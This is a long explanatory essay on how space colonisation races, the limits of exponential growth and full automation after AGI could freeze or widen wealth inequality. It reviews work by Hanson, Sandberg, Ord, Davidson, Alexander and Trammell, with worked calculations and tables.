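If two lineages start from neighbouring stars and move at the same speed, each spreads into its own part of the sky, and their shares of the territory become stable. If one is faster, it spreads sideways ahead of the slower one and eventually surrounds it. The slower lineage then has a fixed number of stars while the faster one's territory keeps growing, so the faster one's share approaches 100% as long as there are unowned stars to reach. The slower lineage need not lose any of its stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a nation or company that took the resources of space first could come to dominate the others without making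 them poorer in absolute terms.

The starting gap has a limited effect here, as it does in the compounding formula. A lineage that begins with 1,024 times the resources of another has a lead of ten doublings, which is a century in the example. If it then moves at a fifth of light speed and the poorer one moves at a third, the poorer lineage overtakes it 250 years after the richer one set out. If both move at a third of light speed, the richer lineage stays 33 light years ahead. That lead could matter a great deal if the leaders took most of the good stars, but it would matter much less if they took only a few, because followers close behind would still find plenty of unclaimed stars.

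The model doesn't predict which people would be rich, because it includes no people, inheritance or markets. A lineage is a line of colonies, which might belong to one owner or to billions. The model also includes no returns to whoever paid for the first seed, so a billionaire on Earth might fund the winning lineage and own none of its stars a thousand years later.

The colonists at the front of the race spend almost everything on the next launch, so their lineage can hold a vast territory while its members have little to consume.

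### Enforcing a claim

Much of this depends on the assumption that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned that assumption on a mailing list in March 1998, just after Hanson circulated an early version of the paper. Dai suggested that with perfect property rights, the problem would be fairly simple, because people would divide up the stars before anyone left and each owner could then settle their share at their own pace.

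Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that he had not modelled property rights, and that catching violators would be the hardest part. He called them "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before it legally opened in 1889. Because the wave already moves at the highest speed colonists can sustain, pursuers can go faster only by letting their numbers shrink. The resources needed to catch sooners therefore grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

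Pursuers who choose the 90-year stay in the table gain ten years on the wave each generation but lose half their colonies. To catch sooners 33 light years ahead, they would need to start with about a thousand colonies for every one that arrives. If the sooners were 67 light years ahead, the pursuers would need about a million.

Dai proposed that other colonists in the same area could attack the violators' descendants. Hanson answered that these colonists would need to treat every probe as an outlaw unless it could prove its ancestry, and that sooners who stayed ahead of the law-abiding colonists might not care. Under the more recent proposal to put a superintelligent enforcer on every probe, other colonists wouldn't have to chase violators.

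Dai (1998), in another post titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, then suggested that the race might happen only at borders. If related colonists occupied a large region and respected each other's claims, they would need to hurry only where they faced outsiders, and the interior might stay almost untouched. Hanson replied the next day that he doubted the interior would stay that way for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see. If Dai was right, a few large owners with short borders might waste much less in a race than thousands of small rivals.

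### When coordination could prevent the race

Ten years after the paper, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described the lives of such colonists a million years from now and asked what could prevent this future. One extreme possibility was a government strong and stable enough to make all colonists keep nearly the same aims for a million years, with each working to stop any neighbour or descendant from deviating. Colonists could then expand slowly if they all wanted to.

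The crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, people there can punish those who leave without permission by sending richer and more advanced ships after them. This becomes harder as growth and innovation slow. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, threats and rewards from the centre no longer affect what happens at the frontier.

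In the 1998 model, colonists have the most reason to leave when growth at home slows. The centre also begins to lose its power to stop them at that point, so any agreement would probably have to be in force before many people were ready to go.

*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later essay on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argues that a world government might ban interstellar colonisation. Distant colonies could ignore its rules on population growth or economic competition, and their freedom would threaten those rules at home. But even one group that escaped and kept expanding could undo the ban.

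Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses Hanson's race as an example of a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. He names a world government, strong coordination between many parties and a strong advantage for defenders as possible ways to avoid such futures. A defensive advantage would do little to stop a race for stars, because a slow lineage could protect the stars it has but not reserve the ones it hasn't reached. In Hanson's 2008 essay, the race happens even though a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it.

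Strong defences do affect who owns the stars after the front has passed. In the 2008 essay, a few colonists may stay behind and develop their star instead of putting everything into another launch. They can then settle empty stars nearby and repel newcomers indefinitely. Selection at the front only weakly discourages leaving people behind, because doing so uses a tiny part of a colony's resources. Most of the settled region could therefore belong to the descendants of those who stopped early, and their habits might have little to do with what wins a race. In the 1998 paper, by contrast, this region is nearly deserted.

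Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the assumptions of the 2008 scenario would fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, and said he meant neither to praise that future nor to warn against it. The scenario assumes, among other things, that no seed can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Colonists then have to stop often to grow and relaunch, and each stop gives faster lineages another chance to pull ahead. Later work on long-range probes challenges this assumption.

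## 2012 to 2018: why a race might waste little, and why the frontier is finite

Hanson's race is wasteful because colonists travel from star to star, and at each stop the lineages that sacrifice more for the next launch pull ahead. Between 2012 and 2018, several researchers argued that colonists would make far fewer stops than he assumed, and that they would run out of reachable stars before selection had much effect.

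### Racing first and living well later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run effects of advanced AI, argued in 2012 that colonists who care about more than expansion can keep up with those who care only about expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations setting out into empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. He reasoned that the Eudaimonians can race just as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then use what they have claimed to support good lives.

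The Eudaimonians' probes must also carry the instruction to stop and do so. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a large engineering library, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its data, and the data would be a small part of its mass. Shulman guessed that this might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would matter much more than this delay.

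Cosmic expansion limits the race to some billions of light years, too short a distance for a speed advantage of one part in a trillion to decide it. If space went on forever, that advantage would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and would have surrounded their rivals. The limit also reduces waste, because colonists have a reason to burn a star's resources only while there are free stars left to aim at. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so colonists with few or no further launches to make would get a large part of the territory.

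The plan requires probes to keep the same goals for billions of years. Shulman thought this feasible because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors much better than living things can. The plan also requires each lineage to wait before enjoying its stars, because one that starts early still falls behind.

Shulman's argument is weaker when applied to rival owners on Earth. His civilisations start from different places, so each is closer to some stars than its rivals are. Owners on Earth would start from the same place, and if a star belongs to whoever arrives first, a four-day lead could decide who gets it. They would split the stars fairly evenly only if they had similar budgets and if luck during the flight changed arrival times by much more than four days, which seems likely over billions of years. The argument removes most of the advantage of caring only about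 expansion, but not the advantage of being rich.

### Direct flights to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how colonists could skip most of the stops. Robots would first take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would take about 31 years. The swarm would then power launchers that fire probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator and, in most designs, a rocket to slow down.

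| Rocket for slowing down | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

These times assume that the launchers get all the power the swarm produces. With 500-tonne replicators, which Armstrong and Sandberg took as an upper bound, the launches would take about 940 to 11,400 years, still far less time than the flights would take.

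A replicator that reached a galaxy would build another swarm there and send probes to all its stars at almost the same time, so nearly every reachable star could be settled in two or three generations. By contrast, colonists who flew 100 light years at a time, as in the invented example of Hanson's race, would need 100 million hops to cover 10 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that with only two or three generations, selection would have little opportunity to favour wasteful colonists, and the people who sent the first probes could more easily keep control of the project.

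They considered their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the design. The number of probes needed for one arrival rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. They estimated that at 99% of light speed, about 31 probes would have to set out for one to arrive, and rounded this up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the number would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. Colonists would then have to fly more slowly, build tougher probes or make shorter flights, and shorter flights would bring back some of the selection in Hanson's model. The disagreement therefore depends partly on the density of dust, which astronomers can measure.

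### What racing costs

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would happen if two groups set out from the same place and tried to claim as many resources as possible. He assumed both had reached the limits of technology and could turn matter entirely into energy. He also assumed that nobody could seize a claimed resource, because its owner could destroy it first and leave the invader with a loss. Sandberg acknowledged that this threat may not deter an invader who wants something other than resources.

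Each group divides its matter between probes and the energy to launch them. If a fraction f becomes probes, their speed is

v = c·√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. A group that turns half its matter into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed, and one that turns a tenth into probes can reach 99.5%.

In the simplest case, the richer group wins everything. It sends the same number of probes to the same stars as the poorer group and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster. The poorer group could concentrate its resources on a few stars and send faster probes there, but if the richer group knew this, it could do the same and still win. Under these assumptions, even a small gap in wealth could decide who gets every unclaimed star, which is a more extreme result than compounding produces.

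The poorer group still has a chance if the richer one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sends a probe to a target 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, and it arrives after 240 years. The poorer group, which can manage only 55%, first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. Its probe arrives after 214 years, including the time spent gathering resources. But if the poorer group needed 40 years to put those resources to use, as Sandberg and Armstrong had estimated earlier, it would lose, because even light would take 200 years to reach the target. The strategy works better over longer distances, although the richer group could copy it.

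Racing uses only a small share of the available resources, because the volume from which colonists can gather energy grows with the cube of its radius. To give each probe a hundred million times as much energy, they would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. By Sandberg's figures, the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed.

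He found two cases in which a group might rationally spend much more. If most probes die on the way, it may need to send huge numbers for one to survive. If rivals have all reached the highest possible speed, each may send extra probes to raise the chance that one of its own lands first. He also warned that rules are hard to enforce over long distances, so bad rules, or none, at the start could still lead to major waste.

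Sandberg also found that some stops would be worthwhile, because cosmic expansion slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light could reach about 4 billion light years, or 7.5 billion if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed. Colonists could then reach about six times as much volume. Each stop adds a generation, but a journey of 60 billion years would include only about 60 generations. Very fast probes gain less from stopping, so the fastest colonists would have less reason to do it.

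### Head starts and faster ships

If two groups start from the same place and travel at the same speed, whoever launches first wins every target, even with a lead of one day. A faster ship can overcome this. A ship that leaves d years later at speed v₂ catches one travelling at v₁ after a distance of

L = d / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

with distances in light years and speeds as fractions of the speed of light. The table shows how far a faster ship must travel to make up one year, ignoring cosmic expansion, and how much more kinetic energy it needs per kilogram.

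| First ship | Later ship | Distance to make up one year | Extra energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 99% | 10 light years | 4.7 times |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110 light years | 3.5 times |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 1,110 light years | 3.3 times |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 11,110 light years | 3.2 times |

Suppose one family launches probes at 99% of light speed and another launches a year later at 99.9%. The first family gets the stars within 110 light years, and the second gets everything beyond, which is 99.9% of the volume within 1,100 light years. The head start is worth very little against a rival who can use 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. The second family doesn't need to be richer, since it could use the same total energy to send a smaller mass of probes.

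Waiting can also be worthwhile when technology is improving. Sandberg calculated that over a billion light years, it's worth waiting a year for a speed increase of about a billionth of light speed. The richest people at the time of the transition might therefore gain little by launching at once, because later ships could overtake theirs. This would change once ships reached a maximum speed set by dust, heat or radiation. Money couldn't buy faster ships after that, so an early launch would again determine who arrived first.

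Money could still buy extra probes. Suppose two owners each have half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy, which is divided in proportion to what each spends. Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, and ends up with three quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have one whole galaxy's worth.

The outcome is different if one owner starts with 99% of the first galaxy and the other with 1%. The poorer owner spends everything. The richer owner does best by spending 9% of a galaxy, because beyond that point extra probes use up more resources than they win. The richer owner then gets 90% of the second galaxy and the poorer owner 10%, so the ratio of their holdings falls from 99 to 1 to about 18 to 1. If the prize were vastly larger than what they already owned, both would spend everything and the ratio would stay at 99 to 1. With the same starting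 gap, the richer owner may therefore take everything if money buys speed, but her share may stay the same or shrink if it buys only extra chances.

This kind of competition could destroy half or even all of what two owners have, but if they started with one solar system and were competing for the reachable universe, that loss would be tiny compared with what they could gain. Waste would become large only if their descendants repeated the contest in each new galaxy, with most of that galaxy's resources at stake each time.

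### Could faster travel bring the waste back?

A ship's kinetic energy rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so colonists could in principle burn any amount of fuel trying to outrun their rivals. But extra speed soon saves very little time. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% of light speed more than triples the energy and shortens an 11,000-year trip by about one year. Most of the resources colonists might burn also lie behind the front of the expansion. By the time anyone has stopped to harvest them, the front may be too far ahead for the energy to help.

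Probes that gather material without stopping would be a more serious problem. Such a probe could copy itself in flight and arrive all over a galaxy at once, while an ordinary probe has to spread out from a single landing site. If it left 10,000 years after an ordinary probe and travelled at the same speed, the ordinary probe's descendants could have spread at most 10,000 light years from the landing site before it arrived. That would cover about 4% of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, and the later probe's copies could take most of the rest. Colonists would then have a reason to strip space of material along the way, and they would leave what remained moving so fast that others could hardly use it.

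However, a moving probe must bring everything it collects up to its own speed. This takes a lot of energy and may slow the probe so much that it loses the race. If a probe could gain more than it lost by collecting material, Hanson's prediction of widespread waste would become much more plausible, even with direct flights between galaxies.

### The ceiling on compounding

Physics also limits how long fortunes can keep growing exponentially. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about 20 trillion times as much. Power use would reach the Sun's output after about 44 doublings, which would take about 1,040 years at 3% growth a year and about 117 years at 30%. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts present power use lower, at 1.2 × 10¹³ watts, which would add less than one doubling.

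After that, people can use much more energy only by reaching other stars or by finding a way to get energy out of matter faster than the Sun does. Even if they spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of time. Its growth rate after t years is

3/t.

The volume grows by 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. It doubles each time the time since departure increases by 26%. After a thousand years of expansion, the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000.

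The 44 doublings limit how far two fortunes can diverge while both grow exponentially. Suppose the richer family's wealth grows as fast as the economy, and the poorer family starts with a hundredth as much. The table shows the ratio between their fortunes when the economy reaches the Sun's full output.

| Poorer family's growth rate, compared with the richer's | Doublings for the poorer family | Final ratio |
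|---|---|---|
| The same | 44 | 100 to 1 |
| 99% as fast | 43.6 | 136 to 1 |
| Two-thirds as fast | 29.3 | 2.6 million to 1 |
| A quarter as fast | 11 | 860 billion to 1 |

Faster growth across the whole economy doesn't change these ratios, because if both families' wealth grew ten times as fast, the economy would reach the ceiling in a tenth of the time. With a one-point advantage, the owner in the earlier example who began with a billionth of all wealth would reach half of it only after about twice as long as 3% growth could last. The ceiling therefore prevents a small advantage from turning into near-total ownership through time alone. But it still allows astronomical inequality if saving rates differ as much as the earlier 80% and 20%.

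Once that growth ends, shares depend increasingly on who claimed which stars. If two owners expand in different directions without blocking each other, and one travels 10% faster, she ends up with 33% more volume, but that ratio stays constant. At equal speeds, a thousand-year head start would give one owner only 0.3% more volume after a million years. The gap becomes much larger if one owner can block the other, as in Sandberg's race, where the winner takes every target.

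The ceiling applies to energy, so wealth could keep growing for a while if people found better ways to use each watt. Owners' shares could also diverge after physical growth had nearly stopped if thrifty owners kept buying stars from others who were willing to sell.

### How much is within reach

Ord calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of the galaxies we can currently observe. The rest are receding too fast to reach because the expansion of space is accelerating. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already passed this boundary.

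All the starlight in the region is about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or about 66 doublings of the Sun's output. Colonists could not complete these doublings nearly as fast as economies grow. Even at the speed of light, they would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies. At a tenth of that speed, they could only ever reach about a thousandth of the region.

Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting. Ord estimates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a million-year delay would put only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Waiting a year would be worthwhile for even a tiny improvement in safety or speed. But if one owner waits while rivals launch, the rivals could take every star that owner was aiming for. The pressure to hurry comes almost entirely from this competition, so everyone could agree to a long delay and lose almost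 nothing if they could trust each other to keep to it.

These limits assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, but Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration stopped, the boundary might disappear, and a lineage that travelled a trillionth faster than its rivals might eventually have enough room to surround them. The volume would still grow no faster than the cube of time, so this would take far longer than any divergence on Earth.

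If her probes spread at close to the speed of light, an owner on Earth would never hear from most of the galaxies they reached. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how far from home a colony can be founded and still send back a signal. At close to light speed, seven-eighths of the volume that colonists eventually settle is too far away. Even at 26% of light speed, half of it is. Colonies in these regions could pay no income to an owner who stayed on Earth, and she could never find out whether they still recognised her claim. If she wanted someone to enforce it or use the stars on her behalf, she would have to send them with the probes.

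## 2024 and 2025: the argument that AGI would freeze present shares

Physical limits would eventually stop every fortune from growing, but AI might fix each person's share of wealth long before then. On 28 December 2024, L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, published *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argued that people who own a lot of capital when machines take over all work would have a permanent advantage, because nobody could overtake them by working.

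### Why nobody could work their way up

Rudolf's argument starts from the fact that money is surprisingly bad at buying talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. Elon Musk's SpaceX started two years later and far outperformed Blue Origin, despite having much less funding for most of its history. Rich people struggle to recognise talent in fields they don't know, talent is scarce, and the best people often care more about a mission than about pay. Founders with little money can therefore beat established owners.

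AI that can do all work would remove these obstacles. Anyone who could afford the computers could run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher, and an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders. Rudolf also expects that people will no longer be able to reach the top through science or writing. Politics might change least, because voters will probably still want human politicians.

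This explains why poor people couldn't rise, but not why the rich wouldn't pull further ahead. Scott Alexander gave a reason in January 2025, when he summarised the essay on Astral Codex Ten. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. The ratio between the families with $10 million and $100,000 would stay at 100 to 1.

Wealth might become much more unequally divided before the shares froze. Alexander notes that stock in AI companies could first rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. The loss of wages would also widen the gap. At 5% interest, thirty years of wages at $50,000 are worth about $770,000 today, so someone with $10 million is about 11.5 times as rich as a worker who expects those wages and has $100,000 in savings. If wages disappear, the ratio rises to 100 to 1.

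### Power without workers

Rudolf later added a note to the essay because many readers thought he was mainly worried about inequality between individuals. His main point was that when machines replace labour, society has less reason to care about people, while those who already hold power become more effective and harder to remove.

Since the industrial revolution, states have needed educated workers and prosperous consumers to compete with each other. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, so governments have to take their demands seriously. If machines ran the economy and the army, people without capital would lose this bargaining power along with their wages. They could keep the same share of the world's capital and still have much less influence over how they are treated.

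In Rudolf's best case, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives well, but people matter mainly because of what they or their relatives did before AGI. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy holds almost unchecked power.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander gave eight reasons to doubt that this future would arrive or be as bad as it sounds. One is that AI might kill everyone first. Another is that AI might be so benevolent that it evened out wealth on its own, but he wasn't optimistic about this, because companies and governments prefer AIs that obey them to AIs that follow their own moral judgement.

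He finds it "pretty likely" that governments will step in. Voters who tolerate large fortunes while capitalism drives growth may be less tolerant of rich people who live forever and don't work. If taxes pushed the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy, existing fortunes would make up a shrinking share of total wealth, and he concludes that everyone would end up equal.

A wealth tax's effect on shares depends on how the revenue is used. If a government takes 2% of all wealth each year and divides it equally among everyone, and everyone invests the payment, then a fortune's excess over the average, measured as a multiple of that average, halves every 35 years. Someone with 100 times the average would have about twice the average after 230 years. But if people spent the payments, the tax would slow every fortune's growth by the same two percentage points and leave shares unchanged.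 Today wages can keep the economy growing faster than taxed fortunes. After full automation, growth has to come from investment, so the recipients or the state would need to invest the revenue for the tax to change shares.

Rudolf doubts that governments would redistribute so much. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes past large reductions to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He also notes that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies. Alexander's prediction requires voters to keep control of governments, and governments to keep control of AI or at least prevent any one group from monopolising it. If they manage that, the history in *The Great Leveler* may be a poor guide, since governments have never had an economy that could grow so fast without workers. But voters would have little power against an army that no longer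 needed soldiers.

Artificial wombs and robot nannies could let a rich person have thousands of children and divide an estate among them, but Alexander still expects some fortunes to stay whole.

He worries less about space. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, or more than 130 million stars for each billionaire. The rich might live together on their own world, or rule separate planets and compete for settlers by offering them better lives. They might also leave everyone else on Earth and fill the galaxy with their descendants. Inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient could then be very low, however badly people on Earth lived, because the rich descendants would far outnumber them.

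Another of Alexander's scenarios shows that equal returns keep wealth shares fixed only among people who start investing at the same time and save at the same rate. Suppose wealth multiplies a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has only the next payment. After a thousand years, eight billion people born before the transition might live alongside 92 billion born after it, and the older group would have had centuries longer to invest.

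Alexander's last two possibilities are that there might be little left worth buying, and that people might move into virtual worlds where they could be as rich as they liked. He admits these scenarios are speculative.

He thought anyone who still wanted to prevent a permanent aristocracy would do better to focus on the structure of AI companies than on a wealth tax, which powerful politicians were already failing to pass. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with further profits going to a nonprofit, but was planning at the time to change this arrangement. He also suggested that governments ask companies to make their AIs obey the government over the company if the two conflicted.

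### Moving bottlenecks

Some critics of the freezing argument think "capital" is too broad a category. Once machines make skilled work cheap, the inputs that limit how many more machines can be built become valuable, perhaps chip factories, electricity or rare minerals. The owners of those inputs would grow richer relative to other owners of capital, and the advantage would shift again when a different input became scarce.

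Suppose power stations make up 5% of all wealth and their value rises tenfold while other prices stay the same. They would then make up about 34%, and someone who owned only restaurants would lose nearly a third of their share. But an investor who owned the same small fraction of everything would keep the same share. Alexander recommends index funds for a similar reason. Nvidia may do well early on, but he thinks its chip design is intellectual work that a superintelligence could replace, and he notes that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM.

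When bottlenecks shift, the richest owners can therefore change, but people who own nothing gain little, because power stations and chip factories are capital too.

### Machines that build machines

In 2025 the debate turned to how quickly capital could grow once it no longer needed workers. Robots could mine ore, make steel and assemble more robots, and the new robots could do the same. A self-replicating probe could settle a star by the same process, but here it starts in factories on Earth.

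*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. It also accounts for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce itself. If labour were free and factories ran round the clock, output could double in about ten months. Allowing for the cost of robots and computers, harder mining, cleaner energy and construction delays raises the doubling time to about 14 months. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years.

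None of this requires technology beyond full automation. A robot that cost $30,000 and did $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the US economy would first need several years to shift towards heavy industry, with machinery taking up about 16 times its present share of output. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, so according to the analysis, they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

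A head start is much more valuable when output doubles quickly. When output doubles every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent history, a country that starts a year before an otherwise identical rival has only 2.3% more output. If output doubles every year, the country has twice as much as its rival, and if it doubles every month, 4,096 times as much.

If growth rates are equal, the ratio then stays constant. A lead of one doubling disappears quickly if the leader reaches a limit that doesn't hold back the follower, because the follower needs only one more doubling to catch up. But the leader might use that time to secure its position. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss how having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

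### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson had examined the economic side of this in August 2025, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argued that growth might keep accelerating after AGI, because countries could turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. He illustrated this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a larger country grows faster. The table shows two countries that don't trade or share technology. The leader starts with twice the follower's output and initially grows at 5% a year.

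| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 to 1 |
| 18 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 to 1 |
| 19.8 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 to 1 |

The equation gives infinite output after 20 years, so it can only describe growth before it reaches physical limits. Until then, the head start keeps growing in value, unlike in the simple compounding formula.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest in this case. Davidson thinks the US might reach that share by leading in AI, much as Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

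Cutting off trade would still reduce the leader's output, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines it might fall to a third of its previous level at first. If the leader's economy later doubled every few weeks, it could make up that loss very quickly.

He takes copying more seriously. Followers can take apart a robot, train their own AI on a rival's answers or steal designs, which is much easier than inventing everything themselves. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If American AIs taught German workers to build robots in German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany, though American companies might still collect much of the profit or buy the factories.

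Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might hesitate, because a majority of them could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal owners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then outgrow the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

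Davidson also considers whether one company could amass more physical capital than the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. It would need to keep a monopoly on the best AI all that time and stop governments from intervening. He calls this unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

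### Resources that nobody owns yet

Copying the leader's technology helps a follower catch up only if there is still room to grow. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so industry that spread through the solar system could use about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives, which is 30 doublings. If the leader claims most of that energy first, the follower can learn every technique and still have little energy left to grow with.

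Suppose two equally large economies automate at different times, double at the same speed and claim resources in proportion to their size until none are left. The leader's final share depends on how many doublings ahead it was.

| Head start | Leader's permanent share |
|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 67% |
| 3 doublings | 89% |
| 7 doublings | 99.2% |
| 10 doublings | 99.9% |

Davidson gives the example of a US that temporarily produces 90% of world output. If everyone stayed on Earth, other countries would catch up once American technology reached its limits, but the US lead would become permanent if it took 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime. The US might take more than 90% if the first country to arrive could shut out the others, but Davidson leaves open whether this would happen. Other countries might also see the danger and insist on a share.

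MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already listed races for resources beyond Earth among the main challenges of the transition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a single country or company could use a temporary technological advantage to take unowned resources in the solar system and become permanently dominant without military action. He estimates that with agreements to leave those resources alone for now, industrial growth would stop at a level about a billion times lower.

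Unclaimed resources in space undermine the assumption that everyone earns the same return. When all investors have equally good advice, they bid up the price of any promising asset until it is no better an investment than the others. An unclaimed asteroid has no price, so whoever gets there first pays only the cost of the trip. Small investors could share the gain if they already owned part of the company that claimed it. If they bought shares once everyone expected the claim to succeed, the price would already include most of the profit.

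### What would have to be true for shares to freeze

An owner's wealth grows at the rate

s·r + u + b,

where s is the fraction of income saved, r is the return, u is the value of newly claimed resources and b is what the owner receives from the state minus what they pay in tax. The last two are yearly amounts divided by the owner's wealth. Shares stay frozen only if this sum is the same for everyone.

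Investors with equally good advice may still earn different returns, because they may take different risks and some will be luckier than others. Their returns would match reliably only if they all owned much the same mix of investments.

Saving rates would also have to match, which Alexander's summary leaves out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two equally large countries whose economies could each grow at a continuous rate of 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

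Unowned resources would leave shares unchanged only if everyone claimed them in proportion to their existing wealth.

The freezing argument also requires that governments not redistribute wealth, and even a basic income could break this condition. If both families in the earlier example receive $50,000 a year forever from a public fund, save all of it and earn 5%, the payments are worth $1 million today to each family. The ratio of their fortunes then falls over time from 100 to 1 towards 10 to 1.

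## December 2025 to 2026: the argument that full automation makes fortunes diverge

Shares of wealth stay frozen after full automation only if owners save at the same rate and earn the same returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think such equal rates are unlikely. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published on 29 December 2025, a year after Rudolf's essay, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Patel summarised the argument by saying that the heirs of today's most patient and skilful AI investors would probably control every galaxy, and that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

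### Why returns would stop falling

As long as production needs workers, building more machines lowers the return on each one. If capital's share of income stays at 30%, doubling the machines per worker cuts that return by about 38%.

Once machines can do all the work, a shortage of workers no longer pulls returns down. In the simplest model of such an economy, output is proportional to capital:

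Y = A·K,

where Y is a year's output, K is the amount of capital and A is what each unit of capital produces. Doubling the capital doubles output, so the return doesn't fall. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the formal models and found that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and lower labour's share of income, even if machines did no research.

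This can affect wages even if firms don't automate every industry. If machines can build robots without human help, robots cannot stay much more expensive than other machines. Their price then limits wages in any job a robot could do.

### How unequal the starting point would be

If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would only raise income inequality to the level of wealth inequality. In the United States, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The essay originally gave the wealth figure as 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS. Trammell replaced it in January 2026, after the report had gone offline, because he suspected an error.

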